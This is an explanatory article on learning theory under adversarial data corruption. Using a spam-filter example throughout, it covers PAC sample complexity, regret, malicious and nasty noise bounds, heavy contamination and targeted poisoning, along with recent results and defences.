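# Learning from deceptive data: what sample complexity and regret bounds say about the limits

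## What do sample complexity and regret measure, and what can the adversary do?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data a program needs before its predictions become reliable. Most of its guarantees assume that the data are a fair sample of the world. One branch drops that assumption and studies learners whose data an adversary can corrupt, choose or shape for its own ends. Its results include methods that work under a stated amount of interference and proofs that no method can work beyond a certain amount.

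An email provider might train a spam filter on messages its users have reported as spam or as legitimate. A spammer could then open a few hundred accounts and report its own advertisements as legitimate. The provider could still fit a rule to the reports, perhaps very well, but it would no longer have any assurance that the rule would sort future mail correctly.

That assurance used to come from two conditions, which Servedio (2025) sets out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The examples must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the learned rule must be tested on that same distribution. Servedio illustrates the second condition with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, and may get little use from that knowledge in a rain forest. Planted reports violate both conditions, because they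 do not come from the distribution of real mail and the spammer can choose each one based on the others.

### Learning from a fixed sample

The standard model without an adversary is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives n labelled examples drawn from an unknown distribution and outputs a prediction rule, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same distribution. The learner also has a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class. In the realizable case, some rule in the class fits the true labels perfectly, and the learner must reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the agnostic case, there may be no such rule, so the learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best rule in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest n that suffices for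 given ε and δ, whatever the distribution.

The obvious method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. For a finite class in the realizable case, ERM can return a bad rule, meaning one with error above ε, only if that rule agrees with all n training examples. If the examples are independent, a given bad rule does so with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). If the class holds N rules, the chance that any bad rule agrees with every example is at most N·e^(−εn), which is at most δ once n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

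The calculation is useless for an infinite class, and even very simple classes can be infinite. Suppose the filter gives each message a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the class consists of all rules of the form "spam if the score is at least θ". Let θ* be the true threshold, and suppose the learner sets its threshold at the lowest score among the spam examples. It then misclassifies only messages that score between θ* and its own threshold. Its error rate can exceed ε only if all n examples missed the interval just above θ* that has probability ε, and the chance of this is again at most e^(−εn). So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough, or about 300 for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, even though the class is infinite.

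The important property of the class is how flexibly it can label points. It *shatters* a set of points if its rules produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can label any single score either way, but can't label the lower of two scores spam and the higher one legitimate. Linear rules on p features, with a free constant term, have d = p + 1.

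In the realizable case, the optimal sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, as Hanneke proved in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). For some classes, ERM can need more samples, of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, according to a lower bound by Bousquet and colleagues described in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025). In the agnostic case, the optimal order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε², and ERM attains it, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. ERM can fail for partial concept classes, whose rules may leave some points undefined, but Zou (2026) obtained the same agnostic rate for them in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*.

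At ε = 1%, going from 1/ε to 1/ε² raises the number of examples from 100 to 10,000, before constants. In the realizable case, the learner can discard a rule after a single contradiction. In the agnostic case, every rule makes some errors, so the learner has to compare error rates. A rate measured on n examples fluctuates randomly by an amount of order 1/√n, so detecting a difference of ε takes n of order 1/ε². This can happen even without noisy labels. Ben-David and colleagues consider labels that are a fixed function of the message, but one outside the class, and an earlier result by Ben-David and Urner shows that order 1/ε² examples are still needed whenever two rules in the class can differ on unboundedly many points, as thresholds on a line can.

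Between the two cases lies a continuum. Write τ for the error of the best rule in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error exceeds τ by at most a constant times

√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n,

which matches the known lower bound. At τ = 0 the first term vanishes and the realizable rate is left, while for τ well above zero the first term dominates. ERM misses this bound when τ is small but positive, by a factor of √ln(1/τ) according to Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. The constant that Mathiasen and colleagues prove is 7·10⁸, so the bound describes how error shrinks as data grow and is no guide to how many emails a provider should collect.

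If the spammer returns and reports one message with a score of 0.1 as spam, the learner that uses the lowest spam score moves its threshold to 0.1 and blocks nearly everything. ERM would misclassify that one report rather than lower its threshold so far, provided enough genuine legitimate messages score between 0.1 and θ*. But a learner that tolerates odd reports can no longer discard a rule after a single contradiction, and the fast realizable rate depended on doing so.

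### Learning round by round

A working spam filter does not train once and stop. It classifies a message, hears back, adjusts, and the spammer adjusts too. Online learning is the theory of this situation, and it does without any assumption about where the data come from. In the version that Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) use in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, each round t, from 1 to T, has three steps:

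1. The adversary presents an unlabelled example xₜ.
2. The learner announces qₜ, the probability with which it will predict the label 1.
3. The adversary reveals the label yₜ, which is 0 or 1, and the learner suffers the loss |yₜ − qₜ|.

The loss equals the probability of a mistake in that round. The adversary sees qₜ before it reveals the label, but not the outcome of the learner's coin toss.

With no distribution there is no error on fresh draws to measure. If the sequence is realizable, meaning that some rule in the class fits all of it, one can simply count mistakes; the best bound any deterministic learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension L, which plays the part for sequences that d plays for samples. On arbitrary sequences a bare count is uninformative, because the adversary can make the labels random and every learner will then be wrong about half the time. The usual measure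 is therefore regret. If aₜ is the learner's choice in round t (a prediction, or more generally an action) and ℓₜ(a) is the loss that action a would have brought in that round, the regret is

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

In classification, the minimum runs over the rules in the hypothesis class. Both sums cover all T rounds, but the second must use the same choice in every round. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* points out that the comparison would be hopeless without some such restriction, since the best sequence of choices in hindsight may never lose.

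A learner succeeds if its regret is sublinear, meaning that R(T)/T tends to zero. Regret of √T, for example, amounts to 100 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so the excess per round falls from 1% to 0.1%. A learner with sublinear regret can still make many mistakes. If the best threshold is wrong on 30% of the messages, a learner with low regret will be wrong on about 30% as well.

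The coin toss in step 2 is necessary. If a deterministic learner sees the same message in every round and the adversary always reveals the label the learner did not predict, the learner is wrong T times. Of two thresholds that disagree about this message, one is wrong at most T/2 times, so the regret is at least T/2.

Regret is closely related to error in the PAC model. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes regret as the online counterpart of estimation error, the gap between a predictor and the best one in its class. When the data are independent draws, a standard conversion turns a low-regret learner into one with an ordinary statistical guarantee.

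How well a learner can do also depends on the feedback it gets after each round. Under full feedback, it learns the loss of every action. Under bandit feedback, it learns only the loss (or reward) of the action it chose. The name comes from a gambler at a slot machine with several arms, who finds out only what the pulled arm pays. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the problem back to a 1933 paper. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because "wrong" then reveals the right answer, but it matters a good deal with ten. Cesa-Bianchi's foreword adds a third case, a spam filter whose users give feedback only on the mail that reaches their inbox, so the filter may block a sender by mistake and never receive the report that would correct it.

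Scarce feedback helps an adversary. A learner with bandit feedback has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they still are, and because it rarely tries them, it has little other data to check a false reading against.

### Clean and corrupted loss

Regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule on the data the learner was shown. If some of those data are false, a learner can have low regret and still perform very poorly. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive: 600 legitimate ones with a score of 0.2, 300 of the spammer's advertisements with a score of 0.7, and 100 other spam messages with a score of 0.9. Planted reports mark all 300 advertisements as legitimate. A filter that always classifies messages scoring above 0.8 as spam agrees with every report, so its regret on the reports is zero. On the true labels it makes 300 mistakes, while a threshold of 0.5 would have made none.

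A better method would not have helped the provider here, because the reports would look exactly the same if users really wanted the advertisements. An indistinguishability argument is a proof that relies on two different truths producing the same data, and many of the field's impossibility results have this form.

A bound means little unless we know which data it measures loss on. Corrupted loss is measured on the labels or rewards the learner saw, and clean loss on those that would have appeared without the adversary. Bounds for a fixed training sample usually use clean loss, meaning that the learner trains on examples the adversary has tampered with and is tested on clean ones. In the fully adversarial online protocol, the adversary's labels are the only labels, so there is no separate clean loss to measure. A regret bound from that protocol therefore doesn't directly protect the spam filter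 against planted reports.

When the tampering is limited, a bound on corrupted regret also gives a bound on clean regret. Let C be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary made to any action's loss in that round. The learner's total loss differs by at most C between the clean and the corrupted data, and so does that of the best fixed action, so clean regret is at most corrupted regret plus 2C. In the example, C is 300, which allows a clean regret of up to 600; the actual figure is 300. The conversion adds little to the bound while C is small relative to T, but once C is a constant fraction of T, the bound is no longer sublinear.

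### How adversaries differ

"Robust to an adversary" can describe theorems with almost nothing in common. To make such a claim precise, four things must be specified, and the first is what the adversary can control. It may flip labels without changing the messages, or replace whole examples. In a clean-label attack, it adds or selects examples whose labels are all correct, so checking every label would not reveal the attack. In online problems, it may distort only the feedback or choose the entire sequence.

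There are two main measures of how much an adversary can interfere. For a fixed sample, the corruption rate η is the share of training examples the adversary controls, so η = 5% means 500 examples in a sample of 10,000. For feedback, the corruption budget C is the total amount by which the adversary can change the rewards across all rounds. With C = 50, it can shift the reward by 1 in 50 rounds or by 0.1 in 500.

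Adversaries also differ in what they see before they act. When the learner is given a fixed sample, a sample-oblivious adversary chooses its corruption before the examples are drawn, while a sample-adaptive one inspects the examples first and can use its share of corruption where it does the most damage. For sequential problems, *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) makes the usual distinction between an oblivious adversary, which fixes all losses at the start, and an adaptive one, which chooses each loss based on the play so far. Regret is simple to interpret against an oblivious adversary, but against an adaptive one, different actions would have led to different losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a separate measure, policy regret, to account for this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012). Sequential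 adversaries can also differ in what they see within the current round. Weak corruption happens before the adversary sees which action the learner drew, and strong corruption happens afterwards.

An adversary that sees more is never weaker, because it can ignore the extra information. An impossibility proof for an oblivious adversary therefore also holds for an adaptive one with otherwise equal powers, and any guarantee against the adaptive adversary also holds against the oblivious one.

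Finally, most theorems assume that the adversary wants to make the learner's loss as high as possible, which is the safe assumption. Real spammers have narrower aims. One may need only a single advertisement to get through and not care about the filter's overall accuracy. A legitimate sender who is slightly misleading to get past the filter wants only its own mail delivered, and may even be glad if the filter works well on everyone else's.

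The main models combine these choices as follows.

| Model | What the adversary alters | How much | What it sees first | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training sample | Labels, or whole examples | A share η of the sample | Nothing of the sample (sample-oblivious) or all of it (sample-adaptive) | High error on clean data |
| Targeted poisoning | Training examples; in clean-label attacks all labels stay correct | A share or a fixed number of examples | Usually the sample and the target | One particular wrong prediction |
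| Adversarial sequence | Every example and label | All T rounds; in the realizable case some rule must fit them | Nothing (oblivious) or the play so far (adaptive) | Many mistakes or high regret |
| Smoothed sequence | The distribution behind each example, and the label | All T rounds, but no distribution may be too concentrated | The play so far, but not the coming random draw | High regret |
| Sequence with abstention | Extra examples in an otherwise random stream, with correct labels | Any number of rounds | The play so far | Mistakes, or needless refusals to predict |
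| Corrupted bandit feedback | The rewards the learner observes | A total of C | The play so far, without (weak) or with (strong) the current action | High regret |
| Corruption of unknown size | Training examples or feedback | η or C, unknown to the learner | As in the corresponding model with known η or C | High error or high regret |
| Reactive environment | Later losses, in response to the learner's actions | All T rounds | All the learner's earlier actions | High loss compared with another course of action |
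| Strategic data suppliers | Their own reports or features | Only the data they supply | Often the learner's rule or method | A decision in their own favour |

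## How much error does a fixed share of corrupted examples force?

In 1985, a year after he introduced PAC learning, Leslie Valiant proposed a version in which an adversary supplies some examples. Under this *malicious noise*, each example is genuine with probability 1 − η; otherwise, the adversary fills the slot with any message and label. The adversary knows the earlier examples, but its slots are chosen at random. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removed that restriction in 2002. Under their *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole genuine sample before choosing which share η of it to replace. They also considered *label-only corruption*, in which the adversary chooses examples just as freely but can change only their labels.

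A spammer who opens accounts and files false reports is close to a malicious adversary, because every genuine report stays in the data. Someone who broke into the provider's database would be a nasty adversary, because they could choose which reports to overwrite. In all these models, some rule in the class labels every genuine message correctly, and the learner's error is measured on new genuine messages.

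### A floor that more data cannot lower

Under malicious noise that corrupts a share η of the examples, no amount of data can guarantee that a deterministic rule has error below η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) traces this bound to Kearns and Li (1993). The proof is an indistinguishability argument.

Suppose one newsletter makes up a share η/(1 − η) of genuine mail, and the class contains two rules, one of them true, that disagree only on whether the newsletter is spam. The adversary uses every example it controls to show the newsletter with the wrong label. A genuine copy of the newsletter arrives with probability (1 − η) · η/(1 − η) = η, and a planted copy also arrives with probability η. The newsletter therefore makes up a share 2η of the data and is labeled "spam" half the time and "legitimate" the other half. The rest of the data look the same whichever rule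 is true, so the learner cannot tell which one is. Either label it chooses for the newsletter is wrong under one of the two rules, and the error is then η/(1 − η).

At η = 10%, the newsletter makes up 11.1% of genuine mail. Out of 10,000 reports, about 1,000 show it with the true label, 1,000 with the false one, and 8,000 concern other mail. A filter that always gives the newsletter the same label can be wrong on 11.1% of genuine mail. A filter that flips a fair coin for each copy is wrong on 5.6%, whichever label is true. Biasing the coin only makes the worst case worse, because it raises the error under one of the two possible labels by as much as it lowers it under the other.

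With ten million reports, there would be a million of each kind, and the learner would be no better able to choose between the two labels. Ordinary sampling error shrinks because chance fluctuations average out, but here the labels are evenly matched by design at every sample size. A fixed share of corrupted examples therefore matters just as much in a large sample as in a small one, whereas a fixed number would matter less as the sample grew.

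Under nasty noise, the newsletter can make up a larger share of genuine mail, 2η. The adversary reverses the label on a random half of the copies, which uses up exactly its share η and again splits the labels evenly. A deterministic rule can then be wrong on 2η of genuine mail and a coin flip on η, or 20% and 10% when η = 10%. Because the adversary changes only labels, the same lower bounds hold for label-only corruption.

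Given enough data, ERM reaches the lower bounds on error for deterministic rules. The true rule disagrees with at most about ηn of the n examples, so the rule ERM picks disagrees with no more than that. Under malicious noise, all those disagreements might fall on the (1 − η)n genuine examples, which gives an error rate of η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the rule might also be wrong about the ηn genuine examples that the adversary replaced, which brings the total error rate to 2η.

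These are worst cases over the distribution of genuine mail, but they occur even with a class as simple as thresholds on a suspicion score. One example is the pair of thresholds 0.4 and 0.6, where the newsletter scores 0.5 and no other genuine mail scores between them.

### What randomized rules gain

The coin flip suggests that randomized rules could halve the error, but a learner does not know in advance where to flip. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can get its error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. With a sample proportional to d, the lowest error they achieved was 6/7 of η/(1 − η), which is 9.5% at η = 10%. To approach the lower bound, they needed a sample larger than the set of all possible messages. Blanc constructed a learner that comes within ε of this bound using order d/ε² examples, and also determined the optimal errors for the other models.

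| Corruption | Best deterministic rule, at η = 10% | Best randomized rule, at η = 10% | Examples the randomized learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | half of η/(1 − η) = 5.6% | d/ε² |
| Nasty, distribution of messages unknown | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% | d/ε² |
| Nasty, distribution of messages known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε² |
| Label-only | 2η = 20% | η = 10% | d/ε⁴ |

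The sample sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors. They fall if the provider accepts a slightly worse multiple. For malicious noise, reaching an error of (½ + α) · η/(1 − η) + ε takes on the order of d/(ε(α + ε)) examples. At ε = 1%, raising α from 0 to 0.1 cuts the requirement from 10,000d examples to roughly 900d, but raises the error at η = 10% from 5.6% to 6.7%, before adding ε.

The 3η/2 figure is surprising because the best earlier bounds were η from below and 2η from above. It arises because the nasty adversary can remove evidence. In Blanc's lower bound, the class can label d types of message in every possible way. Two types, A and B, each make up about η of genuine mail, and the other types divide the rest equally. The adversary removes nearly every copy of A and mislabels the few it leaves, so that A looks like any of the rare types. It replaces the removed copies with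 mislabeled copies of B.

The learner now sees B with evenly split labels, so guessing at random there adds η/2 to its error. It also gets A wrong, which adds another η. It may well know that one of the rare-looking types is really a common one with a false label, but it cannot tell which. As long as η is below about 1/3, distrusting the labels of all of them would add more error than it removes. The total error is 3η/2, less a term of order 1/d.

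A learner that knew the distribution of genuine mail would notice that a type which should fill a tenth of the inbox had almost vanished, so the optimal error drops to η in the third row. A trustworthy sample of unlabelled messages, of order d/ε⁴ up to logarithmic factors, is enough to replace full knowledge of the distribution. The provider could therefore use unclassified mail, provided the adversary had not influenced it.

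The learner uses that knowledge to work out, for each rule c in the class, what share of the examples the adversary must have altered if c were true. This share includes examples whose labels conflict with c and examples from regions where the data contain more messages than the known distribution would produce. The learner then looks for a randomized rule whose distance from each c is at most the share for that c. The share for the true rule cannot exceed η by much, so neither can the randomized rule's error. Blanc proved that such a randomized rule always exists, but left open whether a learner can find one efficiently with a routine for ERM, as it can in the other three rows.

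All errors in the table are measured on the true labels. When error is measured on the corrupted labels instead, ERM reaches the optimal error of about η under label-only corruption, without using randomness.

How much a provider gains from randomizing also depends on its mail. If no single message makes up a noticeable share, the learner can make its random choices once, fix an answer for every possible message, and have a deterministic rule with nearly the same error. The gap between the two middle columns of the table comes entirely from messages that do make up a noticeable share, like the newsletter. If there are only a few of these, a person could read and label them.

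### How the optimal learner works

Blanc's learner for malicious noise rests on a loss function that does not require knowing which examples are genuine. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate, and let the rules c in the class take the same two values. The learner chooses a number h(x) between −1 and 1 for each message and predicts spam with probability (1 + h(x))/2. The loss of h against a rule c is the average over the training examples of

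c(x)y · (2 − h(x)y) − h(x)y.

If c agrees with the label, the expression equals 2 − 2h(x)y, which is four times the probability that the learner gets this example wrong. If c disagrees with the label, the expression is −2 regardless of h(x). So if the loss is at most zero, the learner's expected number of mistakes on examples that fit c is at most half the number of examples that don't. When c is the true rule, at most about ηn examples don't fit it, and all of them come from the adversary. The learner therefore makes at most about ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n genuine examples, which is an error rate of at most about η/(2(1 − η)).

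Since the learner doesn't know the true rule, it needs a single h whose loss is at most zero against every c in the class. The loss is linear in h and linear in c, which lets Blanc apply von Neumann's minimax theorem and swap the order of the choices. It is enough to show that for every probability distribution over the rules, some h has an average loss of at most zero. This is far easier, because h may now depend on the distribution. If m is the average of c(x) under it, in effect the outcome of a weighted vote on message x, then h(x) = g(m) works for any function g with

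2m/(1 + m) ≤ g(m) ≤ 2m/(1 − m).

Suppose three quarters of the weight is on rules that classify a message as spam, so that m = 0.5. Then g(m) must be at least 2/3, so the learner must predict spam with probability at least 5/6. If the learner instead followed one rule drawn at random in proportion to its weight, it would predict spam with probability only 3/4, which is too low.

The two constraints require g to have a slope of exactly 2 near m = 0. The learner can make g steeper there by taking a majority vote among several randomly drawn rules instead of following one. A majority of five rules gives a slope of 1.875, which is too small, and a majority of seven gives 2.19, which is too large. The learner therefore uses a majority of seven with probability 16/19 and a single rule otherwise, which gives a slope of 2 and satisfies both constraints everywhere. The class of all majorities of seven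 has a VC dimension of order d, like the original class, so the sample size stays proportional to d.

Finding the right distribution over rules takes on the order of 1/ε rounds. In each round, the learner finds the rule against which its current h has the largest loss and adds it to the distribution with a weight that shrinks from round to round. Finding that rule is an ERM problem with weighted examples, so the method is efficient whenever ERM is.

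Randomizing over rules from the class, without taking majorities, can leave the error well above 5.6%. This happens in a small class with ten types of message, where each rule labels exactly one type as spam. With malicious noise at η = 10%, the adversary can make all ten types appear equally often, always with the label "legitimate". If type 4 is the spam, the genuine mail consists of the other nine types, and the adversary has planted type 4 with a false label. Any other type could equally be the spam. A mixture of rules from the class always labels some type as spam, and it must give at least one type a weight of no more than 1/10. If that type is the real spam, the mixture's error is at least (1 − 1/10)/9 = 10%. A majority of three different rules labels nothing as spam, so it makes no mistakes on the genuine mail.

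The optimal learner also depends on the kind of corruption. When two thirds of the reports on a single message say spam, a learner that is optimal for malicious noise must sometimes predict spam with probability at least 3/4, while one that is optimal for label-only corruption must sometimes predict spam with probability at most 2/3. A provider that cannot tell which kind of corruption it faces does reasonably well with the malicious-noise learner, whose error is at most about 3η/2 in every row of the table.

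### Does it help the adversary to see the sample first?

Letting the adversary see the sample before corrupting it does not change the errors in the table. The adversaries behind the lower bounds can all fix their corruption in advance, and for nasty noise the matching learners succeed even when the adversary has seen every example. Those learners are carefully built, though, and an algorithm with a guarantee only against sample-oblivious adversaries might still fail against a sample-adaptive one.

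Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give a general way to protect a learning algorithm from an adversary that sees the sample. Suppose the algorithm needs n examples and succeeds against an oblivious adversary, which shifts a share η of the underlying distribution without seeing the sample. The learner can collect a much larger sample, pick n examples from it at random, and run the algorithm on those. An adversary that sees the large sample can still tailor its corruption to it, but doesn't know which examples the algorithm will use. Blanc and Valiant prove that the algorithm then succeeds with almost the same probability as against the oblivious adversary. The result covers adversaries that replace examples, flip labels, add examples or delete them, each compared with its own oblivious counterpart.

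Even after the random selection, an adaptive adversary can produce data that no oblivious adversary can, so this cannot be proved by showing that every adaptive adversary produces the same data as some oblivious one. Suppose the genuine data are fair coin tosses and the adversary can alter up to half of them. An adaptive adversary can count heads and tails and turn over whichever are fewer, so the sample is all heads or all tails, each with probability one half. Two tosses picked at random from it always match. An oblivious adversary delivers independent draws from one distribution, and no single distribution makes every pair match while also giving heads half the time.

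However, an oblivious adversary that first chooses at random between "always heads" and "always tails" reproduces the data exactly. Blanc and Valiant show that a random mixture of oblivious adversaries can closely imitate any adaptive adversary if the algorithm uses only a random part of the sample. The main step is to condition on the values of a fairly small number of examples, after which the rest behave almost like independent draws. An algorithm that succeeds against every oblivious adversary also succeeds against a random choice among them.

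The proof requires a large sample. Its size grows as n⁴, where n is the number of examples the algorithm needs, and with the squared logarithm of the number of values the adversary can turn an example into. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, n⁴ is already a trillion. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling anyway, but their theorem gives no evidence that it works at realistic sample sizes.

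An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before corrupting it, can force a learner to use more examples than an oblivious one can. Suppose genuine messages are spread evenly over an unknown subset of N possible types, and the task is to estimate the subset's size. Against an oblivious adversary that deletes a share of the data, about √N examples are enough, because the size can be estimated from how often types repeat. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, and then any method needs about N examples. When examples can take infinitely many values, the two adversaries may not be equivalent even with more data. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result on a task that can be solved with a finite sample against oblivious additions but not against adaptive ones.

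### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

Apart from the difference in what the adversaries see, the malicious one in effect only adds examples, while the nasty one also removes genuine examples of its choice. The removals matter little with unlimited computing time, because a brute-force search for the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error of order η in both cases. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two for polynomial-time learners and found that the answer depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of messages.

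If the learner must work for every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. If an efficient learner achieves error ε under malicious noise at rate η for every distribution, then some efficient learner achieves error at most 1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. This is because removing genuine examples has the same effect as changing the distribution they come from, and the original learner already works for every distribution. The extra η appears because error is measured on the original distribution, including the part that the adversary removed. At η = 10%, and leaving out the factor of 1.01, the formula turns the deterministic optimum of 11.1% into 20% and the randomized optimum of 5.6% into 15%. These are the values for nasty noise in the table, so the conversion is nearly optimal.

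This argument accounts for the nasty adversary's ability to remove examples but not its ability to see the whole sample. Blanc and colleagues use the subsampling result to deal with the latter. They also had to replace the standard procedure for a learner that succeeds only some of the time, which is to run it on several batches of data and use a held-out batch to pick the best result. They show that this procedure can fail because a nasty adversary sees all the batches and can coordinate its changes across them, so the held-out batch is no longer an independent check. They give another procedure that works.

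The equivalence fails when the distribution is known and fixed. For any ratio r, however large, Blanc and colleagues construct a class and a rate η such that an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The result assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, a standard assumption in cryptography.

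In the construction, each rule contains a secret key. The labels of some inputs repeat an encoded form of the key many times, and the remaining labels look random to anyone without it. A malicious adversary can contradict a bit of the code by planting the opposite label, but the genuine label stays in the data. The learner sees the conflict, treats the bit as erased, and uses the other bits to recover a short list of possible keys, which it then tests on the random-looking labels. A nasty adversary can overwrite the bit and leave no conflict. Because the codewords are almost entirely zeros, it can turn all the ones into zeros by changing only a small share of the labels, and the learner then sees the same string of zeros for every key.

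This class would not arise in practice, and Blanc and colleagues show that the gap is small for a broad family of learners that ignore contradictions. Such a learner's output stays the same if the same message is added twice, once labeled spam and once labeled legitimate. If the learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, there is an efficient learner that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2 on the same distribution. The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary can imitate one replacement with two additions, one to cancel the genuine example and one to supply the false one. Under the same cryptographic assumption, this factor is necessary. They leave open whether any natural class shows a larger gap.

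### When most of the data are corrupted

At η = 50%, a malicious adversary can match every genuine example with a copy that has the opposite label. The labels then carry no information, and flipping a coin for every message is as good as any other method. So once half the data are corrupt, no guarantee that depends on η alone can be better than guessing. Under nasty noise with an unknown distribution, this happens as early as η = 1/3, where 3η/2 reaches 50%.

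Actual corruption may be far less effective than that. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses a guarantee that accounts for how much the added data conflict with the rest. In its model of heavy contamination, the adversary sees the genuine examples and can add others until the data set is Q times its original size. If Q = 4, up to three quarters of the data may be the adversary's. Let opt be the smallest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on the whole data set, including the corrupted examples. The aim is an error of at most Q · opt + ε on genuine data.

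The product Q · opt is the number of mistakes the best rule makes on all the data, divided by the number of genuine examples. With 1,000 genuine reports and 3,000 planted ones, the bound is 5% if the best rule misclassifies 50 of the 4,000. If the planted reports include a reversed copy of every genuine one, every rule makes at least 1,000 mistakes, so the bound reaches 100%. When Q = 1/(1 − η) and opt = η, the product is Kearns and Li's η/(1 − η). Klivans and colleagues also prove that, for any non-trivial class, no learner can guarantee an error below half of Q · opt, even if some rule in the class fits the genuine data perfectly.

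Because the adversary can only add examples, the genuine ones all remain in the data, and a rule that makes few mistakes on all the data also makes few on the genuine part. ERM therefore achieves the bound, apart from sampling error, and Klivans and colleagues contribute a way to achieve it in reasonable time. If the adversary could also remove an arbitrary share of the genuine examples, the problem would become learning from truncated data, which they leave aside.

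Blanc's learners are also hard to run in reasonable time, since they rely on a routine for ERM. There is strong evidence that learning even linear rules from noisy data is computationally hard without assumptions on the distribution. Klivans and colleagues therefore assume that the distribution of genuine messages is known, that the learner can sample from it efficiently, and that it is *hypercontractive*. Roughly, this means that a low-degree polynomial rarely takes values far above its typical size. Gaussian distributions and strings of independent bits satisfy this condition.

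*Iterative polynomial filtering* builds on a standard method for label-only corruption, which fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and predicts according to whether its value is above or below a threshold. A single planted example can ruin that method, because polynomials grow without limit and an example far from all the others can give even the right polynomial an enormous error. The filtering algorithm removes such examples first. It searches for a low-degree polynomial whose average should be small under the known distribution but is large on the data, deletes the examples on which that polynomial takes extreme values, and repeats until it finds no more such polynomials. The deletion threshold ensures that the algorithm removes few genuine examples. Some planted examples remain, but they can no longer distort the fit by much.

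For nasty noise, the filter gives an error of 2η + ε for any class whose rules low-degree polynomials can approximate. That condition was already enough for efficient learning when only the labels are corrupted, but many researchers had believed that planted messages required a stronger one. For rules that combine k linear conditions ("spam if all k hold") on p features with a Gaussian distribution, the running time is p^(O(log k)) for both kinds of corruption, at an excess error of 0.1.

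Heavy contamination requires a stronger property, called *sandwiching*. Each rule must lie between two low-degree polynomials, one above and one below, that are close to each other on average. For the same combinations of k linear conditions, the running time at Q = 2 rises to p^(O(k⁶)), which is polynomial in p for a fixed k but quickly becomes impractical as k grows. Monotone rules, for which switching a bit on can never change the answer from spam to legitimate, show that ordinary polynomial approximation is not enough. On strings of p independent fair bits, low-degree polynomials approximate these rules well enough for a learner to handle nasty noise in time of about 2^√p, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under heavy contamination, however, Klivans and colleagues show that any learner needs a number of examples exponential in p.

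## What if the adversary wants one particular prediction to fail?

A limit on average error doesn't necessarily protect individual users. Suppose 10% of genuine mail consists of 200 small newsletters that make up 0.05% each, so that about 50 of every 100,000 reports concern any one of them. An adversary that can alter 100 of those 100,000 reports (η = 0.1%) can falsify every report on any newsletter it chooses. The filter may then get only that newsletter wrong, an average error of 0.05% that the provider would hardly notice. But the adversary could have done the same to any of the other 199, so one genuine message in ten is open to attack.

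Learning theorists call this *instance-targeted poisoning*. In the version that Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study, it has four steps:

1. The adversary fixes the distribution of genuine labelled messages.
2. The n training examples and one test message, the target, come independently from that distribution.
3. The adversary sees the whole sample and the target with its label, and replaces up to a share η of the training examples.
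4. The learner trains on the altered sample without knowing the target, and then predicts the target's label.

The targeted error is the probability that the learner gets this prediction wrong. The target is a random message, so a deterministic learner's targeted error is the share of messages on which the adversary could force a mistake if it used its whole budget on that message alone. The adversary poisons the sample separately for each target, so targeted error can be far larger than the average error on any single poisoned sample.

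Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) that in the realizable case a learner can bring the targeted error to zero if the corrupted share vanishes as the sample grows, for example if the adversary can alter only √n examples. One defence is to train on only k examples picked at random. If b of the n examples are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most kb/n, which is 1% for k = 100, b = 100 and n = 1,000,000. With k = √(n/b), k grows without limit as b/n goes to zero, and this chance goes to zero too.

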